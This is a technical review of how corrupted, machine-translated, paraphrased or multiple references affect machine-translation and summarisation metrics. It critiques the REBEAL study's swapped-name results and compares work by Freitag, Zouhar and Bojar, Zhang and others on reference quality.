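The team tested eight metrics. Five use the reference: chrF, BERTScore, and the learned metrics UniTE, xCOMET (a larger relative of COMET that also marks errors) and MetricX-24. The other three are reference-free versions of the learned metrics, so corrupting the references cannot change their scores, and they serve as a fixed baseline.

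For segment *i*, let *aᵢ* be the output's score against the clean reference and *bᵢ* its score against the damaged one. Over *N* segments, the violation rate ν and the robustness gap Δ are

$$\nu = \frac{\text{number of segments with } b_i > a_i}{N}, \qquad \Delta = \frac{(a_1-b_1)+\dots+(a_N-b_N)}{N}$$

The violation rate is the share of segments in which the output scores higher against the damaged reference than against the clean one. The gap is the average fall in score from the clean reference to the damaged one. MetricX counts errors, so lower scores are better, and the team reversed its sign to match the other metrics.

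These are the averages over the three languages for three of the metrics. chrF runs from 0 to 100, xCOMET from 0 to 1 and MetricX from 0 to 25.

| Damage | chrF: fall | chrF: violations | xCOMET: fall | xCOMET: violations | MetricX: fall | MetricX: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 19.7 | 0% | 0.326 | 2% | 8.10 | 1% |
| Source copy | 25.5 | 1% | 0.368 | 1% | 9.56 | 1% |
| Wrong language | 40.0 | 0% | 0.176 | 12% | 0.78 | 14% |
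| Wrong sentence | 26.9 | 0% | 0.463 | 4% | 7.11 | 4% |
| Added content | 13.0 | 0% | 0.123 | 3% | 7.23 | 0% |
| Reversed meaning | 5.3 | 6% | 0.073 | 7% | 1.16 | 4% |
| Swapped names | −43.3 | 98% | 0.060 | 27% | 1.18 | 23% |

Most kinds of damage to the reference lower the scores, which the team counts as the right response. That makes sense if the goal is to test whether a metric detects the damage. It is less clearly desirable for someone using the metric, because the output is unchanged and deserves the same score. Typos in the reference worsened an unchanged translation's MetricX score by eight points out of 25. A metric that disregarded the damage and relied on the source would give nearly the same score with the clean and damaged references.

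Typos leave the reference's meaning intact, yet they lower xCOMET scores more than four times as much as reversing its meaning does. This is partly because the typos affect at least 30% of the text, while a negation may change one word.

On average, xCOMET and MetricX have the lowest violation rates (8% and 7%, against 15% for chrF and BERTScore), and the team concludes that recent learned metrics are more robust. This conclusion depends on the row for swapped names. Without it, the violation rate is about 1% for chrF, 4% for MetricX and 5% for xCOMET.

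### Why a swapped name would raise a chrF score

With chrF, 98% of segments score higher against a reference whose names have been swapped for wrong ones, by 43 points on average. With BERTScore, 95% do.

It is hard to see how changing a name could do this. Suppose the source and the output both mention Vicente Siso, and the reference now says Pablo Picasso. The output loses the character sequences that matched "Vicente Siso" and gains almost nothing. If the output already had the name wrong, its score would rise only if GPT-5.5 happened to pick a similar wrong name. So chrF should usually fall a little. *BLEU Meets COMET* (Glushkova, Zerva and Martins, 2023) describes BLEU and chrF as sensitive to deviations in names and numbers, and learned metrics as less reliable at catching them. The paper discusses errors in outputs, but a mismatched name lowers an overlap metric's score by much the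 same amount whichever text contains the mistake.

REBEAL's procedure, as described, does not explain the rise either. GPT-5.5 received only a list of names and returned a list of replacements, so it could not have reworded the sentences around the names.

The printed example of a reference with swapped names differs from the clean reference in more than names. The English source is "On a full charge, it gives me a runtime of about 4 hours", and the clean German reference is "Wenn sie aufgeladen ist, habe ich eine Laufzeit von etwa 4 Stunden", which contains no name. The version with swapped names is "Weber aufgeladen hält es ungefähr 4 Stunden", a differently worded translation that means roughly "Weber charged, it lasts about 4 hours". The surname Weber stands where a word like "fully" belongs, so the program that looks for names probably mistook an ordinary word for one.

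The swapped references also appear to come from another text, one very close to the outputs. For German, chrF falls by 52.6 points when the reference is in the wrong language. Since chrF cannot be negative, the clean references must score at least 52.6 on average. Swapping the names raises the score by 32.8, to at least 85. The same calculation gives 83 for Korean and about 82 for Chinese. These totals are approximate because only about half to 60% of the segments contain a name. But two human German translations of the same WMT24 segments, both without marked errors, score only about 60 against each other, so a score above 80 would mean that the swapped reference is nearly a copy of the output.

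Segments with more swapped names gain less chrF, which also suggests that the new names don't cause the rise. The team split the segments into thirds by how many names they contain, and chrF rises by 49 points in the third with the fewest names, 43 in the middle third and 33 in the third with the most. The wording of the swapped references may raise the score, with each wrong name offsetting part of the gain.

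The most likely explanation is that the team swapped names in a machine translation, or in a text derived from one, instead of in the clean reference. *ACES* (2022), a collection of test cases for translation metrics, deliberately creates a similar problem. It makes a wrong translation by changing a name or number in a copy of the reference, then pairs it with a correct translation in different words. The wrong translation shares more wording with the reference because only the name or number differs.

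One of REBEAL's other experiments doesn't fit this explanation well. The team asked the language model Qwen3.5-27B to translate the source with a reference in the prompt, and measured how much further its translation was from the clean reference when the one in the prompt was damaged. Swapping names added 1.4 edits per hundred words, while each of the other six kinds of damage added 23 to 25. The team takes this to mean that a model can learn to check names against the source. But if the swapped references really had different wording, one would expect a larger change in the translation. The other six results are puzzling too, since reversing a negation changed the output as much as replacing the whole reference.

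If the explanation is right, the results show little about how chrF handles a wrong name. They also understate how well the learned metrics detect one, because the closer wording would raise their scores too. xCOMET's violation rate falls from 38% in the third with the fewest names to 9% in the third with the most, and MetricX's falls from 30% to 12%. Both metrics therefore respond to wrong names, and the team's conclusion that no metric detects them is too strong. However, *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2022) independently found that COMET is not sensitive enough to wrong numbers and names in outputs.

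### References in the wrong language

The learned metrics' other weakness is in handling references in the wrong language, and it doesn't depend on the names. MetricX's score drops by only 0.78 points when the reference is in the wrong language, compared with 7.11 when it is the wrong sentence in the right language. How far xCOMET's score drops depends on segment length. For German, it gives the shortest segments 0.83, barely below its score with a clean reference, and the longest 0.24.

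A Chinese reference for a German output is useless for chrF, but it still has the right meaning. A multilingual metric that compares meanings can reasonably use it, just as it uses the English source. So tolerating a reference in the wrong language does little harm as long as the output is in the right one.

For *In the Blind*, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) had seven models translate 3,277 documents and used reference-free metrics to pick the best candidate for each. A language identifier flagged 154 of the selected translations as being in the wrong language, and about 145 of these were genuine errors. Most were fluent Russian or Ukrainian where the task called for Kazakh or Belarusian. Nobody had planted these errors, and without the check they would have ended up in the pseudo-references the team was building to score other systems.

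Metrics that take both the source and the reference as input could in principle use one to catch errors in the other. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal, 2026) tested how much three of these metrics rely on each input. For each of 6,902 good translations from *ACES*, covering 14 language directions, it replaced only the source or only the reference with one from an unrelated example.

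| Metric | Original score | Unrelated source | Unrelated reference | Effect of reference ÷ effect of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET (higher is better) | 0.882 | 0.840 | 0.446 | 10.4 |
| xCOMET (higher is better) | 0.846 | 0.438 | 0.236 | 1.5 |
| MetricX-24 (lower is better) | 3.23 | 12.47 | 15.59 | 1.34 |

COMET's score hardly changes when the output is no longer a translation of the source, but it halves when the reference is wrong. The newer metrics depend much more on the source. In MetricX, the reference matters 1.68 times as much as the source for translation into English, and the two matter equally for translation out of English. Gain and colleagues argue that the source should always matter more, because it defines what a correct translation is. But an entirely unrelated reference is an extreme case, and a metric could pass this test and still miss a single wrong fact.

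### Effects on rankings

The REBEAL team also ranked nine translation systems with clean and with damaged references and counted how many of the 36 pairs changed order. For five of the seven kinds of damage, at most two pairs flipped. The other two were worse:

| Metric | Swapped names: German / Chinese / Korean | Wrong language: German / Chinese / Korean |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 7 / 8 / 6 | 0 / 0 / 1 |
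| BERTScore | 6 / 7 / 5 | 1 / 0 / 1 |
| UniTE | 4 / 5 / 4 | 3 / 4 / 3 |
| xCOMET | 2 / 3 / 2 | 3 / 4 / 3 |
| MetricX-24 | 2 / 3 / 1 | 3 / 3 / 4 |

With eight pairs of systems flipped, the new ranking has a Kendall's tau of 0.56 with the original. The team says that damaging the references changes which system comes first, but we can't tell from these counts whether the flipped pairs include the top system.

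If the swapped references came from one machine translation, the flips on the left may have little to do with names. They would have the same cause as Online-B's gain at WMT 2020, where the post-edited Czech reference was built on Online-B's output.

The right-hand side also has a problem. chrF ranks the nine German systems in exactly the same order with Chinese or Korean references as with proper German ones. A German output shares little with a Chinese or Korean reference except digits, punctuation and a few names in Latin letters, so it would be surprising if that overlap ordered all 36 pairs of systems the same way. One possible explanation is that the team replaced only some of the references for this test.

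### Errors that nobody planted

To see whether real errors have the same effect, the REBEAL team used the English–German data from WMT24, which has two human translations of each segment, both annotated for errors. They scored the second translation as if it were a system output, with the first as the reference. They kept only the 288 segments in which the second translation had no marked errors. The first had none in 73 of these and at least one in the other 215.

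chrF averaged 59.9 against the sound references and 52.2 against the flawed ones. xCOMET went from 0.961 to 0.910. This looks like harm from faulty references, but the reference-free metric CometKiwi, which never sees them, fell from 0.963 to 0.895. Relative to the spread of its scores, CometKiwi's fall was the largest of the three. The segments with flawed references are evidently harder or stranger in ways that lower any metric's score, so the falls can't be blamed on the references.

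The team puts more weight on correlations with the MQM scores. chrF's correlation went from 0.14 with sound references to −0.16 with flawed ones, while MetricX's barely changed (0.26 to 0.24). xCOMET's and CometKiwi's each fell by 0.07. On this reading, real errors affect chrF but have little effect on MetricX, as the planted errors did.

But the outputs in this test were chosen because they have no marked errors, so they should all have the same MQM score, and nothing can correlate with a constant. The correlations must be with some other quantity, perhaps the errors in the first translation, which would change what they mean. It is also odd that the first translation has marked errors in 75% of these 288 segments but in only 47.6% of all its segments. The share should be lower here, since a hard passage tends to cause errors for both translators. The team offers the test, which covers one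 language pair and one translation, only as corroboration, and I think it is weak corroboration.

### Combining metrics to limit the damage

REBEAL tested three ways of combining a reference-based score with a reference-free one to deal with the swapped names.

Averaging the two scores leaves the violation rate unchanged, because the reference-free score is the same before and after the reference is corrupted. Taking the lower of the two cuts xCOMET's violation rate from 38% to 21% in the segments with the fewest names, but it does so by using the reference-free score in 55–80% of segments, which means ignoring most of the references.

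The third idea was to treat a large disagreement between the two scores as a warning that the reference is bad. The team measured the probability that a damaged reference produces a larger disagreement than a clean one, where 0.5 is chance. It was 0.85 to 0.88 for references that were copied from the source or were the wrong sentence, but 0.52 for references with swapped names. A developer could therefore use the disagreement to find badly mangled or misaligned references, but not subtly wrong ones.

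The violation rate makes averaging look worse than it should, because it measures only the direction of a change, and averaging halves the size of that change. Gigant, Guinaudeau and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems*, measured correlation with human ratings instead and found that mixing helped.

In one experiment, researchers used summaries of scientific papers from arXiv. People had rated the outputs of 12 systems on 18 documents for relevance, meaning whether a summary contains the main ideas. The researchers replaced a growing share of the reference summaries with three random sentences from the corresponding paper and measured how well ROUGE-1 still agreed with the ratings across systems, averaging the results over 20 random draws.

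ROUGE-1 was sensitive to the replaced references. The paper's own reference-free score is unaffected because it ignores them. It gives weight to word sequences that are frequent in the document but rare elsewhere, then measures how much of the total weight the summary covers, with a penalty for length. Adding this score to ROUGE-1 made the combined metric more robust as the references got worse.

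With the original references, the combination is not always an improvement:

| Correlation with human ratings of relevance | News (CNN/DailyMail) | Scientific papers | Government reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Reference-free score | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Both together | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

On government reports, a developer with good references would lose some accuracy by mixing in the score. The two long-document datasets have only 12 systems each, and Gigant and colleagues chose the score's settings partly by its correlations on these same datasets, so it may do worse on new ones. The score measures relevance, not truth. Its correlation with ratings of factual consistency for single summaries is 0.03 on news and −0.30 on government reports. Mixing it in may protect a ranking from useless references, but won't protect it from references with false or missing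 facts.

The same study also replaced references with the first or last three sentences of the document. For news, the first three sentences may be no worse than the originals, since Stiennon and colleagues' labellers rated them above the CNN/DailyMail references.

### Machine translations as references

A reference can make metrics less reliable even when it contains no errors. *Trained MT Metrics Learn to Cope with Machine-translated References* showed this with system outputs submitted to WMT 2021, replacing the human references with machine translations in which no annotator had marked a mistake. When systems A and B were compared, the reference for each segment came from some other system, so that neither was scored against its own output.

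These references are correct but more literal. A human translated "even in fresh air" as "auch im Freien" (even outdoors), while a machine wrote "auch an der frischen Luft", which follows the English word by word.

The experiment centred on Prism, a metric built from a multilingual translation model. Prism uses the model to "translate" within one language, such as from German into German, and scores an output by the probability of turning the reference into the output and the output into the reference. The original version was not trained on human ratings. The researchers made a second version by training it further on about 280,000 pairs of translations from WMT 2020. In each pair, the same annotator had rated one translation higher than the other, and the model was trained to score that one higher. Any difference between the two versions comes from this extra training.

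The table gives the segment-level Kendall's tau with MQM ratings, averaged over English–German, English–Russian and Chinese–English:

| Metric | News, human references | News, machine references | TED talks, human references | TED talks, machine references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.119 | 0.112 | 0.135 | 0.097 |
| chrF | 0.157 | 0.126 | 0.149 | 0.099 |
| Prism | 0.218 | 0.208 | 0.212 | 0.170 |
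| Prism, trained on ratings | 0.251 | 0.245 | 0.229 | 0.217 |
| COMET | 0.283 | 0.274 | 0.246 | 0.228 |

On news, the training makes little difference to the loss, which is 0.010 for the original Prism and 0.006 for the trained one. On TED talks, it cuts the loss from 20% to 5%. The benefit also appears for English–Russian, which was not in the training data, so the metric did not just memorise patterns in particular languages. A plausible reason for the benefit is that the rated pairs include good translations that differ from the reference, which teaches the metric not to penalise them.

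Machine references hurt more at system level. On TED talks, BLEU ordered 71.4% of system pairs the same way as the annotators when it used human references and 53.2% when it used machine references, while guessing would get 50%. Agreement fell from 73.2% to 53.3% for the original Prism, from 70.3% to 61.1% for the trained one, and from 76.8% to 68.0% for COMET. These percentages are noisy because each language pair has only 13 or 14 systems, and on Chinese–English talks most metrics did slightly better with machine references.

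The researchers recommend avoiding post-edited references, and using trained metrics when references may contain machine translation. The systems they tested all used similar technology from around 2021. Language models now translate more freely, so references made from their output may be less literal, but there is also more risk that a metric shares habits with the systems it scores.

### How far planted errors resemble real ones

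REBEAL based its deliberate errors on those that annotators had marked in WMT's human references from 2022 to 2024. Across nine language pairs, its seven kinds of error correspond to a median of 37.6% of the marked errors. Most of the rest are style errors, which rarely count as serious, or general mistranslations, which often do.

Some kinds of corruption are more realistic than others. Added content occurs in every reference set, about 22 times per thousand segments, and half of the cases are serious. Wrong sentences occur about twice per thousand segments. The evidence for references in the wrong language is doubtful, because the rule the team used to find them may have picked up short untranslated fragments. Real typos are common, but only about 1% count as serious.

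The deliberate corruption is much heavier than what occurs in ordinary references. In the printed example of source copy, the German sentence becomes a jumble that includes "runtime sie aufgeladen charge, hours", which no translation agency would deliver. The wrong names are more realistic, since 87% of the references that contain a wrong name contain only one. But REBEAL gives each repeated mention of a person a different new name, whereas a careless translator would more likely make the same mistake throughout.

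The frequency of errors matters more for rankings. In the three language pairs where annotators recorded name errors separately, they typically found about 24 per thousand segments. Wrong names are everywhere in the flipped pairs, so real name errors at this rate would disturb a ranking far less, unless they happened to favour one system.

Deliberate corruption doesn't favour particular systems, because the team applies it without regard to what the competing systems write. Machine-translated references, which are the ones without errors, are more likely to favour a system. None of the seven kinds of corruption removes a fact from the reference and leaves the rest intact, although omission is the most common error in the E2E test references.

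## What happened when references were replaced or multiplied

Benchmark builders must choose between paying for better references and paying for more of them. To test how much each option helps, several teams kept the systems' outputs and the human ratings fixed, scored the outputs against new references, and checked whether the scores agreed better with the ratings.

### Paraphrased German references

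Freitag and colleagues made new references for evaluating the 22 English–German systems of WMT 2019. Ten professional linguists translated the 1,997 English sentences again, in software that blocked copying from the source and pasting into the translation. Other linguists paraphrased both this new translation and the official reference. In a trial on 100 sentences, a plain request for paraphrases had produced only minor changes, and the metric scores barely moved. The final instructions therefore told the linguists to change the text as much as they could while keeping its meaning, for example by writing from notes without looking at the original.

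Raters also scored how accurately each reference conveyed the English:

| Reference | Accuracy rating (0–100) | Tau between BLEU and human ratings of the systems |
|---|---|---|
| Official translation | 85.3 | 0.72 |
| New translation | 86.7 | 0.76 |
| Paraphrase of the official translation | 81.8 | 0.79 |
| Paraphrase of the new translation | 80.8 | 0.77 |
| The better-rated of the two translations for each sentence | 92.8 | 0.78 |
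| Both translations at once | – | 0.75 |
| Both paraphrases at once | – | 0.79 |
| All four at once | – | 0.75 |

The paraphrases received the lowest accuracy ratings, yet BLEU scores matched human judgments most closely when one of them was the reference. Freitag and colleagues suspect that the ratings partly explain this, because a translation that follows the English word order is easier to check. Even so, the result is evidence against the common belief that the most accurate reference makes the best standard.

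The rise from 0.72 to 0.79 means BLEU ordered about eight more of the 231 pairs of systems correctly. Most pairs are easy to order, and the paraphrase helped most with the hard ones. Among the seven systems that people rated highest, BLEU with the official reference ordered 12 of the 21 pairs correctly and ranked the best system, Facebook's, sixth. With the paraphrase of that reference, it ordered 19 correctly and tied on the other two. Some margins are tiny, such as 15.1 against 14.9 for the top two systems. With the better-rated of the two ordinary translations for each sentence, BLEU ordered 18 pairs correctly, so a more accurate reference helps even without paraphrasing.

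Paraphrasing the references removes trivial matches. In Facebook's output, the 4-gram that most often matched the official reference was ", sagte er ." (", he said."), with 28 matches. Any translator or system that keeps the English sentence structure will produce it. Against the paraphrased references, the most frequent matches were phrases such as "Erdbeben der Stärke 7,5" (a 7.5-magnitude earthquake), with three matches each. The top systems' BLEU scores fell from about 44 to about 15, but a larger share of the remaining matches concerned the content of the sentence.

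Freitag and colleagues compared three more systems. One had learned only from translated sentence pairs, while the other two had also used additional German text to make their output more natural. Raters gave those two 86.1 and 87.8, and the first 84.5. BLEU with the official reference ranked the first system highest, at 39.4 against 34.6 and 37.9. With the paraphrased reference, BLEU ranked the systems in the same order as the raters, though all three scores were between 12.5 and 12.9. Freitag and colleagues worry that researchers may have discarded techniques that improved translation because those techniques lowered BLEU.

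Using several references did not help, although BLEU's designers intended the metric to be used that way. Two ordinary translations are literal in the same ways, so using both still favors literal outputs. Adding paraphrases changes little, because most n-grams that match a paraphrase already match an ordinary translation. Freitag and colleagues recommend a single paraphrased reference.

Paraphrasing the references also raised tau for most of the other metrics tested and on data from another year. On the 2019 data, tau rose by 0.04 to 0.07 for chrF, BERTScore and two other metrics, but not for TER, which counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference. On the English–German systems of WMT 2018, BLEU's tau rose from 0.75 to 0.91.

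### Four grades of Czech reference

Zouhar and Bojar reached nearly opposite conclusions about free translations and multiple references, but they measured agreement on single segments. They used six metrics to score English–Czech outputs from WMT 2020 against each of their four human translations. They computed Kendall's tau on pairs of translations that raters had scored more than 25 points apart. In this table, the first standard vendor is the agency that post-edited machine translation, and the costs are the assumed ones described earlier.

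| Reference | Cost | BLEU | COMET (2022 version) | Average of six metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First standard vendor | 1 | 0.082 | 0.189 | 0.129 |
| Second standard vendor | 1 | 0.103 | 0.195 | 0.141 |
| High-quality vendor | 2 | 0.109 | 0.191 | 0.154 |
| Academics | 3 | 0.103 | 0.192 | 0.147 |
| Second standard vendor and high-quality vendor | 3 | 0.132 | 0.201 | 0.166 |
| All four | 7 | 0.134 | 0.199 | 0.166 |

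The academics' translation was the most expensive and the best by human standards, but the high-quality vendor's translation made a better reference. The academics had avoided translationese and rearranged sentences to suit Czech, which uses word order to mark new information, so the more literal system outputs matched their version less well.

The wording of the reference can greatly change the score of a single sentence. Zouhar and Bojar score one system's translation of the headline "Three Scottish students named among Europe's best" against 13 good references. Its BLEU score ranges from 10 to 100 depending on the reference, and the best human translation gives the lowest score.

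In the German experiment, freer references had worked better. The difference probably comes from the level of measurement. Free wording makes individual sentence scores more erratic, which lowers agreement at segment level. These random variations largely cancel out over a whole test set, but the unfair advantage of literal systems does not, and free references reduce it.

The choice of vendor made little difference for a strong metric. The 2022 version of COMET had a tau between 0.189 and 0.195, depending on the vendor. The 2020 version scored 0.172 to 0.185 with a reference, and its reference-free counterpart scored 0.171, so even the best of the four translations added only 0.014.

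Correcting the human translations helped a little more. Zouhar and Bojar tested versions that laypeople, translation students and professional translators had post-edited. The professionals' corrections raised the average tau by 0.025 for the first standard vendor's translation but by only 0.002 for the academics' translation. Laypeople's corrections raised it by 0.011 to 0.019, more than the students' did. This is hard to explain and may be due to chance, since the dataset is so small.

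Using several references helped more than using the best single one. Averaging each output's score over all four translations gave a tau of 0.166, and taking the highest score gave 0.165, compared with 0.154 for the best single reference. When Zouhar and Bojar drew references at random from the originals and their corrected versions, most of the gain came from the first few, and going beyond seven added almost nothing. At system level, a new reference mostly repeats patterns the others share, but at segment level it also gives a good output another chance to match, which explains why BLEU improved here and not in the German experiment.

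### Dividing a budget between better and more references

Zouhar and Bojar also wrote an algorithm for deciding which translations to buy. Each vendor has a cost (1, 1, 2 and 3 in the order of the table) and a usefulness score (1, 2, 4 and 3). The algorithm works as follows:

1. Buy one reference for every segment from the cheapest vendor.
2. Choose at random whether to add a reference or upgrade one. A setting fixes how often each happens.
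3. To add one, pick a segment and a vendor that has not yet translated it. Vendors whose usefulness most exceeds their cost are the likeliest picks.
4. To upgrade one, replace a segment's reference with one from a more useful vendor.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the money runs out.

With the main experiment's settings, the high-quality vendor is about three times as likely as the academics to get a particular segment in step 3. The best mix depends on the budget. On a budget of two or three times the price of the cheapest set, buying some higher-quality references was better than buying a second reference for every segment. On larger budgets, several references per segment became worthwhile. Buyers can also split a test set between vendors. If a better vendor writes the references for a quarter of the segments, the metric gains about a quarter of the benefit of using that vendor for the whole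 set.

The test of the algorithm is somewhat circular, because Zouhar and Bojar took the usefulness scores from the same data they tested it on. The table also shows a good purchase without the algorithm. The second standard vendor and the high-quality vendor together cost 3 and give a tau of 0.166, which is as good as all four translations at a cost of 7. Spending the same 3 on the academics alone gives 0.147. These prices are guesses and the data cover one language direction, so the exact mix may not work as well elsewhere.

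An alternative is to translate fewer sentences several times each. Zouhar and Bojar cite a 2013 study of older translation systems in which 100–200 sentences with six or seven references each were about as good a test set as 3,000 sentences with one reference each. The smaller set would require at most 1,400 translations instead of 3,000.

### New summaries for old news articles

Poor references do the clearest damage in summarisation. Zhang and colleagues compared how ROUGE-L ranked systems with how human ratings of faithfulness, coherence and relevance ranked them. On XSum, the rank correlation (tau) was 0.71 for coherence but −0.27 for faithfulness, so choosing systems by ROUGE-L would have tended to favour those that wrote less faithful summaries. On CNN/DailyMail, the tau for faithfulness was 0.54.

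The metrics agreed best with people on the qualities that the references had. XSum's references are mostly coherent, but they often contain facts missing from the article. Pegasus and BRIO were fine-tuned on references like these, and raters judged 57–58% of their summaries faithful, compared with 97% for the best instruction-trained version of GPT-3 prompted without examples. Training on the references teaches a system to add details in the journalists' style, which makes its summaries resemble the test references more closely even when the details are wrong.

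Zhang and colleagues then hired six freelance writers to summarise 50 articles from each dataset, and three writers summarised each article. They paid $4 per summary, which took 12 to 15 minutes, and asked for about 50 words in the style of a newsletter. In a sample of 100, raters judged 93% of the writers' summaries faithful, compared with 64% of the original references from the two datasets. When Zhang and colleagues scored the XSum systems against the writers' summaries, the correlation between ROUGE-L and faithfulness became positive.

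The writers' greater accuracy may not be the only reason. They saw the whole article, including the opening sentence that XSum removes, and wrote summaries that were longer than the original references. Each article also had three of these new summaries, and the test covered only 50 articles. Still, the outputs and the ratings were the same as before, so neither the systems nor the raters can have caused the negative correlation.

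At the freelancers' rate, one new summary for each article in the CNN/DailyMail test set would cost about $46,000. A reference in the E2E restaurant dataset cost 1/200 of what the freelancers were paid per summary.

### How much depends on the writer

Even careful writers summarise the same document very differently. *References Matter* measured this on three datasets: news articles with 11 human summaries each, documents from 12 genres with five each, and news articles with up to four very short ones each. It scored each human summary against the others for the same document. ROUGE-L averaged only 25 to 29 out of 100, so an acceptable summary would look like poor system output on this metric.

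For a typical article in the first dataset, ROUGE-1 scores spanned about 35 points across the human summaries and less than 20 across all the systems' summaries. The two ranges come from slightly different sets of references, so they are not strictly comparable. Even so, the choice of human writer can change a score by more than the choice of system.

In *References Matter*, rankings by BLEU and ROUGE changed a lot when the researchers drew different references. On the very short summaries, however, all metrics gave stable rankings, with an average tau above 0.7 between draws, presumably because a 75-character limit leaves little room for variety. BLEURT and METEOR, which also matches synonyms and word stems, were fairly stable on every dataset even with one reference. The paper recommends metrics based on language models where a dataset has only one reference, with METEOR as an option that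 needs less computation.

A stable ranking can still be wrong, so the researchers also compared the metrics with human ratings of individual summaries. For news summaries by older systems, agreement was weak but improved as they added references. For summaries that Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and two smaller language models wrote of texts from the 12 genres, they found almost no agreement, and extra references did not help. Raters had scored the models' summaries about as highly as the human ones, with an average coherence of 4.75 out of 5 for Claude and 4.54 for people. When quality varies this little, a metric has few real differences to detect, and differences in wording probably affect its scores more.

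### References written by language models

A language model can write references far more cheaply than a freelancer, and two papers used GPT-3.5 to add references for the WMT 2022 translation systems. *Not All Metrics Are Guilty* (Tang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) had it rewrite each human reference in ten ways, such as changing the sentence structure, using synonyms or making the language less formal. *Towards Multiple References Era* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) had it write 40 translations of each source sentence, with or without seeing the human reference. Both papers scored each output against all the references and took the highest score, unless the metric had its own way of combining references.

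This is the percentage of system pairs that each metric put in the same order as the expert ratings:

| Metric | Tang and colleagues: one reference | With ten rewrites | Zeng and colleagues: one reference | With 40 translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 71.5 | 77.7 | 70.8 | 76.6 |
| chrF | 75.9 | 78.5 | 73.3 | 78.4 |
| COMET (2020 version) | 82.8 | 83.9 | 83.6 | 85.4 |
| BLEURT | 84.7 | 84.7 | 84.7 | 86.4 |

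The metrics that match words or characters gained most, as one would expect if the extra references mainly supply alternative wordings. They still trailed learned metrics that used a single reference. By keeping only the GPT-3.5 translations that differed most from one another, Zeng and colleagues raised BLEU to 81.3%, using a version that splits words into smaller pieces. CometKiwi, which needs no reference, reached 78.8%.

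Tang and colleagues found that averaging over the references often lowered segment-level agreement below that of the single human reference, while taking the highest score raised it. For Zouhar and Bojar's human translations, averaging was slightly better. The difference may arise because GPT-3.5 was told, among other things, to change the tense and tone. An average gives a reference in the wrong tense as much weight as the others, whereas a maximum usually ignores it. This would also explain why the results hardly changed after filtering out the roughly 5% of rewrites that GPT-3.5 judged to have a different meaning.

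A faithful rewrite of a reference keeps its errors and omissions. If the human reference for Cotto omits the price, ten faithful rewrites will omit it too, and an output without the price will have ten more chances to match a reference closely. Zeng and colleagues' method is safer in this respect because GPT-3.5 is given the source and can include what the human translator left out.

Extra references can also limit the effect of leaked test data. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned BLOOMZ, a language model whose training data probably included the test set, to translate from Japanese to Chinese. It got a higher BLEU score than a strong translation system because its outputs resembled the published references. It had no such advantage against new references. They report that using several references with BLEU largely corrected the error, while learned metrics were harder to protect from the leak.

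Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization*, went further and discarded the human references. They had the language models Qwen1.5-72B and Llama2-70B write two-sentence summaries and tested them as references on the ratings that Zhang and colleagues had collected. This is the system-level tau of ROUGE-L:

| References | XSum, relevance | XSum, coherence | CNN/DailyMail, relevance | CNN/DailyMail, coherence |
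|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| By Qwen1.5-72B | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| By Llama2-70B | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

Agreement improved most on relevance in XSum, where the original references were weakest, and fell on coherence, where they were strong. Part of the gain may come from shared style. Many of the rated summaries came from language models, and raters liked those from instruction-trained models best, so a reference in a similar style would raise their scores whatever they contained. Xu and colleagues average over two reference writers in their own benchmark because models from one family may score higher against that family's references, but this doesn't remove the effect of traits that all such models share.

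*BLEUBERI* (2025) tested BLEU on answers to general instructions and found that BLEU agreed better with human preferences when it had more machine-written references, especially from stronger models. Kanojia and colleagues, who generated references for translation by machine in 2026, warn that such references inherit the weaknesses of the systems that write them and of the metrics that select them.

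### The dispute over whether reference quality matters

In *The Impact of Reference Quality on Automatic MT Evaluation*, Hamon and Mostefa (2008) found that reference quality hardly mattered when evaluating translations between English and Spanish and from Chinese into English. Professional translators checked 600 words of each reference and gave penalty points for errors, and agencies had to correct any reference with 40 points or more. Corrections lowered the average from about 71 points to 23. The systems' BLEU scores before and after correction had a correlation above 99%, and their rankings had a correlation of 96–100%.

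Mathur, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Results of the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task*, had two independent references for five language directions, as well as paraphrased references for English–German. Kanojia and colleagues report that the metrics' agreement with people in that study varied very little with reference quality. The German paraphrases, the XSum results and a finding at WMT 2023 that very poor references badly damaged the metrics suggest that reference quality matters more.

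Zouhar and Bojar think the earlier result differs because translation systems were much worse in 2008, a limitation Hamon and Mostefa suggested themselves. If a system makes a mistake in nearly every sentence, most mismatches with the reference come from the system's errors, and a few errors in the reference have little effect. But *REBEAL* reports that the human reference ranked below the best system in every 2024 WMT evaluation that used MQM, so a mismatch is now much more likely to come from an error in the reference.

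The German data partly support this explanation. Changing the reference made a modest difference across all 22 systems and a large one among the best seven. But the best systems are also the closest together, which may be why the reference mattered more for them. In the Cotto calculation, one system's lead over another depends on the difference between their error rates, so it is the same whether they omit the price in 5% and 10% of outputs or in 55% and 60%. When the lead is small, a slight bias in the references is enough to reverse it.

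System quality cannot explain the 2020 result, because those systems were a year newer than the German ones. The references probably explain more, since Mathur and colleagues mostly compared one professional translation with another. A similar swap in the German experiment, from the official reference to the new translation, raised BLEU's tau only from 0.72 to 0.76, a difference of about five of 231 system pairs. The human ratings in 2020 could also have hidden an effect. For three of the five directions, crowd workers compared each output with a reference translation instead of the source, so those ratings depended on a reference.

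Hamon and Mostefa's corrections were smaller still. Half of them changed about 5% of the words or fewer, and changing 0.5% of the words in one reference cut its penalty from 54 points to 26.5. Edits that small could hardly affect an n-gram metric, however good the systems were. Hamon and Mostefa also had no human ratings, so their experiment shows that the rankings stayed the same but not whether they were right.

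A reference that shares traits with some systems can badly distort a ranking even when the systems differ widely in quality. XSum's systems ranged from very poor to very good, yet its references reversed their ranking on faithfulness. Those references shared a habit with the systems trained on them, just as the official German reference shared its literal style with some systems and the post-edited Czech reference shared its wording with Online-B.

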